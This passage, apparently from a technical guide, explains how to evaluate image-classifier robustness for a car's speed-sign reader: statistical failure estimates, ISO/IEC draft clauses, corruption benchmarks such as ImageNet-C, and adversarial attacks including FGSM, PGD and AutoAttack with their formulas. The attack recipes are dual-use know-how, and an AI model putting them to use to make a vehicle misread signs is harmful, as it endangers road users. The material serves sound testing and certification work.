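Other groups kept plain sampling and focused on guaranteeing the accuracy of the estimate. *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2021) combines sampling with Chernoff bounds, which limit the probability that a sample average is far from the true value. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a closely related bound, ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.001²), or about 2.6 million, samples are enough to estimate the failure probability p to within 0.1 percentage points with 99% confidence, regardless of the network. Taking that many samples is feasible, but an error of 0.1 percentage points is too large to be useful if p is one in a billion.

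*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also describes a hypothesis test with uniform sampling and error rates that the user can set. Its null hypothesis is that the network is robust, the opposite of the one Tit and colleagues chose. A fragile network can therefore pass if the sample is small, as with the significance tests in TS 4213.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate the probability that a random perturbation causes a misclassification, and they fit a curve to avoid needing huge samples. Their method records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label for each perturbed input, transforms these values until they resemble a normal distribution, and calculates the probability of failure from the tail. Its successor, gRoMA (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), averages such results over many inputs of one category and bounds the error of the average with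 Hoeffding's inequality. The tail is the weak point, because a thousand values can fit a normal distribution very well in the middle and provide almost no information about what happens six standard deviations out. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue more generally that approximate methods may overlook critical failures and so overstate robustness. They propose exact statistical tests instead.

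When Zhao reviewed the field in early 2025, there were 15 papers on estimators and no benchmark. PRBench, a benchmark Zhao helped develop, followed later that year. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models for it on seven image datasets, using 13 training methods. Some of these methods add random perturbations to the training inputs to lower the failure probability. Others, known as adversarial training, use the most damaging perturbations an attack can find.

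In most cases adversarial training did better on both measures, including the probability it wasn't designed to improve. However, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images and left a wider gap between results on training data and on new data. The results slightly weaken the claim that the worst case is too strict a target. A team that only cares about random noise may still do best to train against attacks, although it can measure success as a probability.

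### The clause in the draft of Part 3

The draft of Part 3 covers these methods in a clause called "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering". Its two main examples are the splitting estimator of Webb and colleagues and the hypothesis test of Tit and colleagues. The threshold is a "critical probability" of violating the property, but ISO/IEC suggest no value for it and require no error rate like α. They also don't specify how to combine results from many inputs. Both methods give one answer per photograph, so the carmaker would have to add its own rule, for example that 99% of a random sample of photographs must pass at 10⁻⁹.

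According to the draft, such methods "are not sound but can explore the entire input space and provide counter-examples". A sound method never certifies a network that has a failing input in the region, so it would not have passed the nine unsafe ACAS Xu cases. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) classes statistical estimation as a kind of verification, alongside formal proof, so the draft's warning is useful to readers coming from that literature.

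The phrase about the entire input space is too broad, because the algorithms explore only the region that the chosen noise can reach. The draft also contrasts this clause with targeted tests, "where the perturbation is known in advance". But splitting also needs a perturbation defined in advance, as a full probability distribution, because otherwise there is no probability to estimate.

The same clause lists two techniques that don't estimate a failure probability at all. One is Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the labels:

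H = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ

Entropy does not depend on whether a network's answer is correct, yet the draft treats low entropy as evidence of robustness. A network that gives 99% to "50" and 1% to "80" has the same entropy whichever number is on the sign. Entropy can also change while the failure probability stays the same. If the raw outputs for three labels are 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83. Multiplying all the network's raw outputs by ten lowers this to 0.0005, but the network still gives every input the same label, so it fails exactly as often as before.

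The other technique is Monte Carlo dropout, from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016). It runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Because the image stays the same, the variance reflects uncertainty about the network's weights, not the effect of noise in the image. The network in the car normally runs with all its units on and gives the same answer to the same image every time. Both techniques may help to flag doubtful images on the road, but neither produces a number that the carmaker could compare with a critical probability.

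### How far to trust a tiny probability

An estimated failure probability can depend heavily on the noise the tester chooses. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, estimated failure probabilities for a digit classifier under two widths of uniform noise. The probability was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ at ±0.15 per pixel and about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at ±0.18, so widening the noise by one fifth made failure some 600 million times as likely. If a carmaker knows its camera's noise only to within 20%, the resulting error in the failure probability could be far larger than the error from an algorithm that is accurate to 10%.

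The failure probability depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its width. In 12 of the 15 papers in Zhao's survey, the perturbation is random noise of limited size on the raw input. Snow over half a sign is practically impossible under such a model, so a failure probability of 10⁻¹² doesn't measure the risk from snow. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate for cases where the distribution is unknown. Estimating very small failure probabilities is better justified when engineers can measure the disturbance directly, as with the sensor noise that increases when a camera raises its sensitivity at night.

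Splitting can also miss failures that its noise model does allow. The algorithm moves its copies towards higher scores, which works if scores rise steadily on the way to a failure. If the failing images lie in a small region surrounded by low scores, probably none of the first 10,000 copies starts near it, and the later rounds refine copies that are heading somewhere else. In the 2023 experiments, Tit and colleagues ran the splitting code of Webb and colleagues on one ImageNet photograph and the classifier ResNet18. Even with many copies and long walks, splitting returned a failure probability of zero, while the reference value was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is not especially small for this field.

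To fix this, they use the network's gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score most. With gradients, the walks moved faster, and the estimates came closer to the reference values for the same number of runs. The estimates don't yet have an error guarantee like the one in their earlier hypothesis test, and the reference value for the digit classifier came from a long run of their own method.

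Estimates of this kind also tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction, even when the estimator is right on average. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, then 99 runs out of 100 might miss the main pocket of failures and report 10⁻⁹, while the hundredth finds it and reports 9 × 10⁻⁷. A tester who runs the algorithm five times will probably see five similar numbers, all too low, so close agreement between runs is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Better checks are to compare the estimate with plain sampling at a wider noise setting, where failures are common, and to run an attack on the same photograph. If the attack finds a failing image where splitting reported zero, the tester knows that failures exist, but not whether they are as rare as the estimate implied.

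## The case for named disturbances at graded severity

A model of small pixel noise leaves out snow, dirt and dusk, no matter how thoroughly it is sampled. A testing laboratory instead lists the disturbances that the sign reader will encounter, reproduces each one at several fixed strengths, and reports how the failure rate changes with strength.

Suppliers have long tested headlamps this way, subjecting them to heat, vibration and salt spray at agreed levels without first estimating how much salt the average lamp will be exposed to. Advocates like the approach because engineers can see from the results what to fix. If the sign reader handles rain but starts to fail at the second level of motion blur, the team can train it on more blurred images or shorten the camera's exposure. They could not identify that weakness from a single failure rate over mixed road images. Another laboratory can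 also rerun the same files years later and compare a new network with an old one at each level.

### How to build a perturbation family

A perturbation family is a set of changes that share a cause and differ in strength, such as fog from thin to dense. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describes two ways to find the causes. The top-down method divides the domain of use into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions, and derives disturbances from each. The bottom-up method starts with field data on failures and looks for causes that nobody had listed. For the sign reader, top-down analysis yields rain, fog and dusk. It could easily miss electronic signs whose lamps flicker too fast for the eye to see, so that an image taken with a short exposure shows some lamps switched off. Engineers would probably learn about this flicker from the first test cars.

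ISO/IEC recommends the top-down process at the start of a project. The draft assigns the bottom-up process to its clauses on separability, reliability engineering and curvature, even though none of the methods in those clauses starts from field data.

The annex on data perturbation in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 provides a useful ready-made list of disturbances. It names seven families for images: homogeneous noise, brightening, vibration and rotation, atmospheric turbulence, blurring, blooming and smear. Blooming occurs when a very bright light overfills one pixel of the sensor and charge spills into its neighbours. Smear is the streak that such a light leaves while the sensor reads out the image. For sound, the annex covers audible and ultrasonic attacks. GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), the Russian edition of the report,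 cites papers on camera shake, simulated turbulence and voice commands that people can't hear. The annex has no separate headings for rain, fog or snow, so a carmaker can't rely on it alone.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), a software library for testing image models, has a longer list of risks. For each one, NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* gives the likely effect on the model, the root cause, the settings in which it matters and the function that simulates it. Sensor noise, for example, comes from poor lighting, high ISO settings (the camera's sensitivity) or overheating. An older version of the list had no function for clouds, video compression artefacts or unstable frame rates. A laboratory should report such gaps with its results, because readers will otherwise assume that every known risk has a test.

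The next step is to write a function that turns a normal image into a disturbed one, preferably with measurable parameters. For the shimmer of air over a hot road, the function in NRTK's *Atmospheric Turbulence Simulation Module* takes turbulence strength, wind speed and viewing geometry as inputs. Its developers acknowledge that it omits some effects of real turbulence and present it as a tool for early screening. Each severity level is then a fixed set of parameter values. For typing errors, the levels could be one, two and four swapped pairs of letters per sentence.

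Disturbances also occur together, and the order in which software applies them matters. Fog lies between the sign and the lens, blur arises in the lens or from movement, the sensor then adds noise, and compression comes last. If a tester adds noise before applying a blur that averages nine pixels, the blur cuts the noise to a third of its strength and makes the test much too easy.

The draft of Part 3 doesn't define the "meaningful combinations" that testers must evaluate. Fifteen disturbances at five levels make 75 single tests, and all pairs of different disturbances, at every combination of levels, make 2,625 more. A carmaker has to prune that list and can use physics to decide which combinations to keep. For example, fog at dusk is common and calls for longer exposures, which add motion blur. A network that fails on 0.3% of signs in fog and 0.4% at dusk may still fail on 6% in fog at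 dusk, because each disturbance removes some of the contrast the network needs to handle the other.

### Checking that the correct label survives

A disturbance can also destroy information in the image. If snow covers the first digit of a 120 sign, only the 20 is visible, and a network that returns 20 has given the best answer the image supports. The tester has to decide whether to count this as a failure of the network or a defect in the test.

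The problem is worse for text. In a non-binding guide to the European AI Act, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) describes a test for a system that detects false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports and creates new versions of each by randomly replacing 5% of the words, or ten words in a 200-word report, with words from a general Spanish vocabulary. If one of these changes removes a "not" or turns a stolen car into a stolen bicycle, the report may contradict itself, and a system that now classifies it as false may be correct.

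The usual remedy is to show people a random sample of altered inputs at each severity level, without showing them the originals first. If they misread 5% of the signs at level five, a network's failure to meet a 1% error limit at that level reflects the quality of the images more than the network's performance. The tester can then drop the level, or keep it and require the network to report that it can't read the sign.

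### ImageNet-C and its score

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the best-known benchmark of this kind in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and applied 15 disturbances, which they call corruptions, at five severities each. Every photograph therefore appears in 75 altered versions. The corruptions are

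- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur;
- snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has its own scale. For Gaussian noise, the five levels are standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.38, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. For JPEG compression, they are quality settings from 25 down to 7.

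Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the results of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is the failure rate of the tested network at severity s of corruption c, and A(s, c) is that of AlexNet, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. A second score looks only at the deterioration. It subtracts each network's failure rate on unaltered images, E₀ or A₀, from every term:

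relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E₀] / Σ [A(s, c) − A₀]

Here is a case with two corruptions and invented numbers. The tested network fails on 25% of unaltered images and AlexNet on 40%.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, tested network | 32% | 38% | 48% | 62% | 80% | 260 |
| Noise, AlexNet | 60% | 72% | 84% | 90% | 94% | 400 |
| Fog, tested network | 32% | 38% | 46% | 56% | 68% | 240 |
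| Fog, AlexNet | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 300 |

The corruption error is 260/400 = 65% for noise and 240/300 = 80% for fog, so the mCE is 72.5%. The relative score subtracts five times the clean error from each sum, which is 5 × 25 for the tested network and 5 × 40 for AlexNet. This gives 135/200 = 67.5% for noise and 115/100 = 115% for fog. In fog, the tested network has a lower error than AlexNet at every severity level, but its error rises more from its clean level.

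Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real networks. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, compared with AlexNet's 100%, but relative robustness had hardly changed between the two generations. Most of the improvement in mCE came from higher accuracy on clean images.

Scores have since improved greatly. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an mCE of about 20% for a large vision model from Meta. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) questions what such scores still measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, but models now learn from billions of web images, many blurred or heavily compressed. Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are rare on the web and also tested people on them in a laboratory. The best models matched or outperformed the best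 human observers.

ImageNet-C is therefore nearly exhausted as a way to rank general-purpose models. This matters less to a carmaker, which wants a network trained on plenty of foggy images. (Whether robustness to familiar disturbances carries over to unfamiliar ones is a separate dispute.) The carmaker can't use the mCE to check a 1% limit, because the mCE is a ratio to the error of a network from 2012. It can, however, copy the benchmark's design and use the raw failure rates. Wang and colleagues called for widely recognised benchmarks in their survey of image recognition, but the draft of Part 3 doesn't name one for images.

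### What an average over severities can hide

The mCE adds up five severities and then averages over 15 corruptions. Suppose two sign readers have these failure rates in fog:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.94% |
| Network B | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.04% |

Only A's average failure rate meets the carmaker's limit, but in dense fog A fails more than three times as often as B. Because the average covers all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, a network can fail on 60% of signs in the densest fog and still pass. If it fails on 0.2% of signs in each of the other 74 combinations, its average is just under 1%.

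Such an average also treats every severity level as equally common, which is almost never true. The laboratory therefore publishes the whole table and applies the limit to each cell. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 takes a similar approach. It requires an evaluation of each part of the domain against its own threshold and a justification for any breakdown into regions, but it does not specify whether a severity level counts as a part.

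The carmaker can reuse the same photographs in all 75 cells, because the bound for a cell only requires independent images within that cell. It also doesn't have to raise the 95% confidence level for each cell. If the network must pass in every cell, a network with one bad cell gets through only if that cell passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, requiring a pass in every cell makes good networks more likely to fail. A network with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every cell has a 74% chance of passing one test of 299 images with no failures allowed, but it would almost never pass 75 such tests if their outcomes were independent. With about 2,550 photographs and 17 allowed failures per cell, it would nearly always pass all 75.

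### Two routes to a verdict in the draft of Part 3

Two of the draft's clauses suit the laboratory's results: "Robustness assessment based on performance drops" and "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation". In a targeted assessment, the laboratory states in advance how the network should respond, for instance by keeping its answer when noise appears. ISO/IEC considers targeted assessment especially useful inside the domain of use, and assessment based on performance drops especially useful outside it. Targeted assessment therefore suits fog better, since fog is inside the sign reader's domain.

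The two routes can give different results for the same outputs. Suppose a network misreads 8 of 1,000 sharp photographs and 12 of the blurred versions, a performance drop of 0.4 percentage points. The 12 failures may include only 2 of the original 8, if blur corrected the other 6 and caused 10 new errors. Then at least 16 answers, or 1.6%, changed. With a threshold of 1%, the network passes on the performance drop but fails a targeted test of stability. The carmaker is concerned with wrong labels, so it would look at the 1.2% failure rate on blurred images, which is also above its limit.

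The draft also distinguishes three types of test dataset.

| Type | Content | Example for the sign reader | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | one collection that resembles production data | 1,000 ordinary photographs, to which software adds fog | either |
| Instance-level contrastive data | pairs that differ only in the disturbance | one sign from one spot, on a clear and on a foggy morning | targeted test |
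| Set-level contrastive data | two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal | 1,000 clear photographs and 600 foggy ones from other roads | performance drop |

Separate collections are easy to find but also the easiest to misread. Suppose a network fails on 0.2% of signs showing a speed limit of 50 and 1.5% of signs showing 120, whatever the weather. If the clear collection contains equal numbers of both, the failure rate is 0.85%. If the foggy photographs come from country lanes and 90% of them show a limit of 50, the rate is 0.33%. Fog then seems to cut failures by more than half, although it has no effect. To guard against this, ISO/IEC requires the targeted disturbance to be the main difference between the two sets. For paired data, the draft recommends that it be the only difference. Software that adds fog to an existing photograph meets that condition automatically, which is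 a large part of the appeal of synthetic disturbances.

### CheckList and tests without labels

For the targeted route, the draft takes its examples from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a method for testing language software called CheckList. A tester first lists capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation or robustness to typing errors, and then writes up to three types of test for each:

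- a minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers;
- an invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the answer alone;
- a directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer a certain way.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. They tested commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and two research models, all of which did well on ordinary accuracy benchmarks. Adding random web addresses and user names to tweets changed the answer in about 7% to 25% of cases, depending on the system. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed it in about 4% to 10%. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList, the team's testing method, wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

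The draft of Part 3 adopts the typing-error test, the web-address test and one directional test, in which the tester adds a positive phrase and checks that confidence in a positive sentiment rises, or at least doesn't fall by more than a set amount. A system that calls every text neutral with the same confidence passes all three, like the sign reader that always returns 50. CheckList's minimum functionality tests catch such a system. The draft treats correctness as part of performance, to be measured separately, so a carmaker that uses the targeted route should report accuracy on normal inputs alongside the robustness results.

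Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester instead checks a relation between outputs. For example, a program that computes sines must return the same value for x and π − x, which a tester can verify without a table of sines. Because these tests need no labels, a carmaker can run them on millions of frames from its cars.

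Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to driving in *DeepTest*, which is also among the works cited in the Russian edition of TR 24029-1. They altered road images with changes in brightness, blur, fog, rain and rotation, and fed them to networks that choose a steering angle. A slightly different angle can be just as safe, so they allowed some tolerance. A test passes if

(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ · MSE

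where θ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θ′ is the network's angle for the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a factor that the tester sets. If the typical error is 4 degrees and λ is 4, the network may deviate by up to 8 degrees. Tian and colleagues found thousands of violations in three networks that had done well in a public competition. The number depends on λ, though, and the tolerance is wider for a network that already steers badly.

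### What a severity level stands for

"Level 3" means little by itself. ImageNet-C draws its fog as a random cloudy texture over the whole picture, regardless of how far away anything is, so no level corresponds to a visibility that a meteorologist could report. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used physics instead in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*. In their model, the brightness of a pixel is

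I = J · t + L · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the brightness without fog, L is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The share t of the original light that remains shrinks with distance. Visibility, the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, is about 3/β. Sakaridis and colleagues used visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, for which t is 78%, 61% and 37% for a sign 50 metres away. At a visibility of 50 metres, it would be 5%. A carmaker can compare such visibility levels with weather records and write them into the description of the domain of use. However, the tester needs the distance to every object in the picture.

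Dirt on a lens has no such unit, so some testers measure how much the input changes instead. The bibliography in GOST R includes the paper that introduced structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch. It also includes Levenshtein's work on edit distance, which counts the single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. These scores put different disturbances on a common scale, but equal scores don't mean equal difficulty. Rotating an image of a sign by a few degrees lowers structural similarity sharply but leaves the sign readable. In text, a single edit can change the meaning of a sentence by turning "not" into "now".

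The severity scale can also come from human judgments. In a standard on evaluating image coding, ISO/IEC (2026) has observers compare images in groups of three and converts their answers into just noticeable differences. This scale suits compression, which aims for changes nobody can see. But a driver notices fog long before it hides a sign, so the sign reader needs a scale based on recognition.

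Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) based a robustness requirement on human perception in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their principle is that a change which doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the network's either. They showed about 2,000 participants images altered by eight transformations, and measured each change with visual information fidelity, an estimate of how much of the original's visible information survives. They then calculated the largest change of each type that didn't make people worse at recognising the images. A network must maintain its performance for changes up to that limit. One version of the requirement compares the network's answers with the correct ones, and another compares them with its answers on the original images. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

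A human limit justifies where the top severity level is set, whereas the five levels in ImageNet-C have no such justification. It also avoids many doubtful labels, because the range ends where people start to fail. But it works better as a minimum than as a target. The best models in *LAION-C* recognised some distorted images at least as well as any human participant, and a carmaker with a night-vision camera may reasonably demand more than human eyesight. Also, a driver who can't read a sign can slow down or look for the next one, but a network that always returns a label has no such option unless engineers add it.

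### Synthetic disturbances compared with real ones

Critics doubt that testing a network on simulated fog reveals much about how it responds to real fog. Researchers have compared networks' responses to simulated and real versions of several disturbances, with mixed results.

For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken. The training methods that reduced failures on the synthetic blur of ImageNet-C also reduced them on these photographs. This supports using synthetic blur to choose between networks, but it doesn't establish that a network with a 0.8% failure rate on synthetic blur will have the same rate on the road.

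The ranking of programs that remove image noise changed when they were tested on real sensor noise instead of synthetic noise. In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) photographed the same scenes at low and high camera sensitivity to get pairs with and without real noise, then tested the programs on them. Several newer methods that did well on synthetic Gaussian noise were clearly worse on the real photographs than BM3D, an older method. One likely reason is that real noise varies with pixel brightness, while the synthetic noise had the same strength everywhere. The study did not test classifiers, but a sign reader trained and tested on uniform noise could have the same weakness.

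Sakaridis and colleagues used images with synthetic fog to train networks that label every part of a street scene, and this improved the networks' results on real foggy photographs. Synthetic fog is evidently similar enough to real fog to be useful for training. This is weaker evidence of similarity than matching failure rates on synthetic and real fog would be, since training on even crude fog might make a network rely less on contrast.

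A laboratory can run the missing comparison itself. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) published *ACDC*, a dataset of about 4,000 street images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, each paired with an image of the same place in normal conditions. The carmaker could photograph signs in the same way on a road with a visibility meter. Suppose the network misreads 8 of 1,000 signs in synthetic fog at a visibility of 150 metres, and 24 of 1,000 in real fog at the same visibility. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. The laboratory then can't label its synthetic level "150 metres" until it has found what the simulation leaves out, which may be as simple as droplets on the windscreen.

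## The case for searching for failures with attacks

Raindrops land on a windscreen independently of the network's weaknesses, but an attacker who wants a car to read a 30 speed limit sign as an 80 can try thousands of changes and keep the one that works. Security researchers therefore test the sign reader by searching for the worst input within stated limits, much as a locksmith tests a lock by trying to pick it. A high success rate on random inputs is not enough to certify that the network can resist such an attack.

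The two kinds of test can give very different results. In late 2020, RobustBench's public ranking of image classifiers included an ordinary network that labelled 94.78% of unaltered test photographs correctly. When an attack could shift each colour value by up to about 3% of its range, the network labelled 0.00% correctly.

### The threat model

A result like 0.00% means little unless the tester states what the attacker was allowed to do. A threat model specifies this in four parts.

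Attacks differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one, such as 80. Untargeted attacks are easier, so withstanding them is a harder test for the network.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, which may be probabilities for every label or just the winning label. Testers usually assume a white-box attacker because secrets leak. The carmaker, for example, puts a copy of the weights in every car it sells.

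The last two parts are a distance measure and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attack may make. If δᵢ is the change to colour value i, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the two most common measures are

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, and ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

Under the L∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under the L2 norm, a budget of 0.5 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack could use the whole budget on one colour value, moving it by half the full range, or spread it evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 image, moving each by about 2.3 steps.

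An attack on image x with true label y succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses perturbation budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. Testers therefore avoid most of the disagreements over labels that arise when, for example, snow covers half a sign.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, typically L = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A white-box attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. It follows the gradient ∇L, which has one component for each colour value in the image.

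Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) introduced the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every colour value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attack then clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

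Small changes to an image can change a network's answer because their effects add up. Suppose the network's raw output for 30 exceeds its raw output for 80 by 4, and changing a colour value can shift that difference by an average of 0.05 per unit of brightness. Changing one value by 8/255 shifts the difference by only 0.0016. If all 3,072 values change by that amount in the directions that favour 80, the total shift is 4.8 and the network outputs 80. The shifts from random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

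This calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way, which is rarely true of a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random image within the budget around x.
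2. Compute the gradient there and move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip each value so that it is again within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 40 times, and stop early if the network misreads the image.
5. If it never does, start again from another random image.

As a formula, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

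With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value can cross its permitted range in eight steps. An attack on 1,000 images with ten starts per image and 40 steps per start needs at most 400,000 gradient computations, which takes little compute for a small network. The number of steps, their size and the number of starts all affect how many failures the tester finds.

### Smallest changes and attacks that see only outputs

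FGSM and PGD work with a fixed budget. Minimum-perturbation attacks instead look for the smallest change that makes the network fail:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

The condition that the label changes is hard to optimise directly because it is either met or not. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) replaced it with a penalty that shrinks as a wrong label's score approaches the correct label's, then searched for the smallest penalty weight that still produced a failure. A tester can also run PGD at several budgets to narrow down the smallest one at which it succeeds. With either method, the smallest change found may be larger than the smallest that exists. The separability metrics in the draft of Part 3 approach that minimum from below.

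Attackers without the weights have slower methods. If they can see the probabilities, they can use the Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020), which recolours a randomly placed square within the budget and keeps the change if the correct label becomes less likely relative to the others. If they can see only the predicted label, they can use the Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018), which starts from an image that the network gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

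Some attackers can avoid querying the target by training a substitute network, attacking it, and trying the resulting images on the real one. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between ordinary networks and from ordinary networks to hardened ones, but poorly from hardened networks to ordinary ones. Keeping the sign reader's weights secret therefore gives the carmaker limited protection.

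### How to score an attack

The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack lower robust accuracy but are excluded from the success rate, so the success rate against a network can be low partly because the network already misclassifies its most fragile images.

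If rᵢ is the smallest change that makes the network fail on image i, with rᵢ = 0 for images it already misreads, then

robust accuracy at ε = the share of images with rᵢ > ε

Plotting this share for every ε gives a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. The median minimum perturbation is the ε at which the curve passes 50%. Each score therefore describes one point on the curve, and which network looks better can depend on the point chosen.

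Here are invented values of rᵢ for two sign readers on ten images, in brightness steps of 1/255 and sorted from the most fragile image to the least:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Network B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The scores are:

| | Network A | Network B |
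|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 60% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 60% | 10% |
| Attack success rate at 8/255 | 33% | 90% |
| Median minimum perturbation | 9.5 steps | 6.5 steps |

Network A does better than B on the median and at the larger budget but worse at the smaller budget, and their curves cross at six steps. A carmaker with a strict limit on failures would probably prefer B, since A fails on four images in ten after changes of three steps or less, which the median does not show. Publishing the whole curve is safest. If only one number can be published, the tester has to choose the budget before seeing the results.

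### One success is proof

An adversarial example proves that a failure exists, and anyone can check it. An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove the opposite, because a better search might have succeeded, and some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value for the images tested:

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

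Computing the true value is generally intractable. Croce and colleagues note that for the usual distance measures it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Formal methods can provide a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value for networks that weren't trained to make proofs easier.

A demonstration that Croce and colleagues publish with their software shows the upper limit coming down. The network, a hardened classifier from 2019, reads 46 of 50 small photographs correctly. A basic PGD attack leaves 29 of the 50 correct, or 58%. An improved version leaves 27, and a second run with a different loss breaks one more, for a final figure of 52%. The network was the same throughout, so the drop from 58% to 52% is entirely due to better attacks. (With only 50 photographs, sampling error is about 7 percentage points on top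 of this.)

When several attacks are combined, an image counts as a failure if any of them breaks it, because an opponent needs only one that works. If three attacks each break a different 20% of the images, robust accuracy is 40%, whereas averaging the three results would give 80%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves, and they have little reason to try very hard. *RoBIC* (2021), another benchmark of image classifiers, adds that the power of an attack depends heavily on its parameters, which research papers rarely specify. Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to take those choices away from the tester. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

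1. PGD with the usual loss and a step size that adjusts itself;
2. the same algorithm with a loss based on differences between raw outputs;
3. FAB, a minimum-perturbation attack, in a version that aims for specific wrong labels;
4. the Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The second loss deals with very confident networks. If the probability of the correct label rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The replacement is

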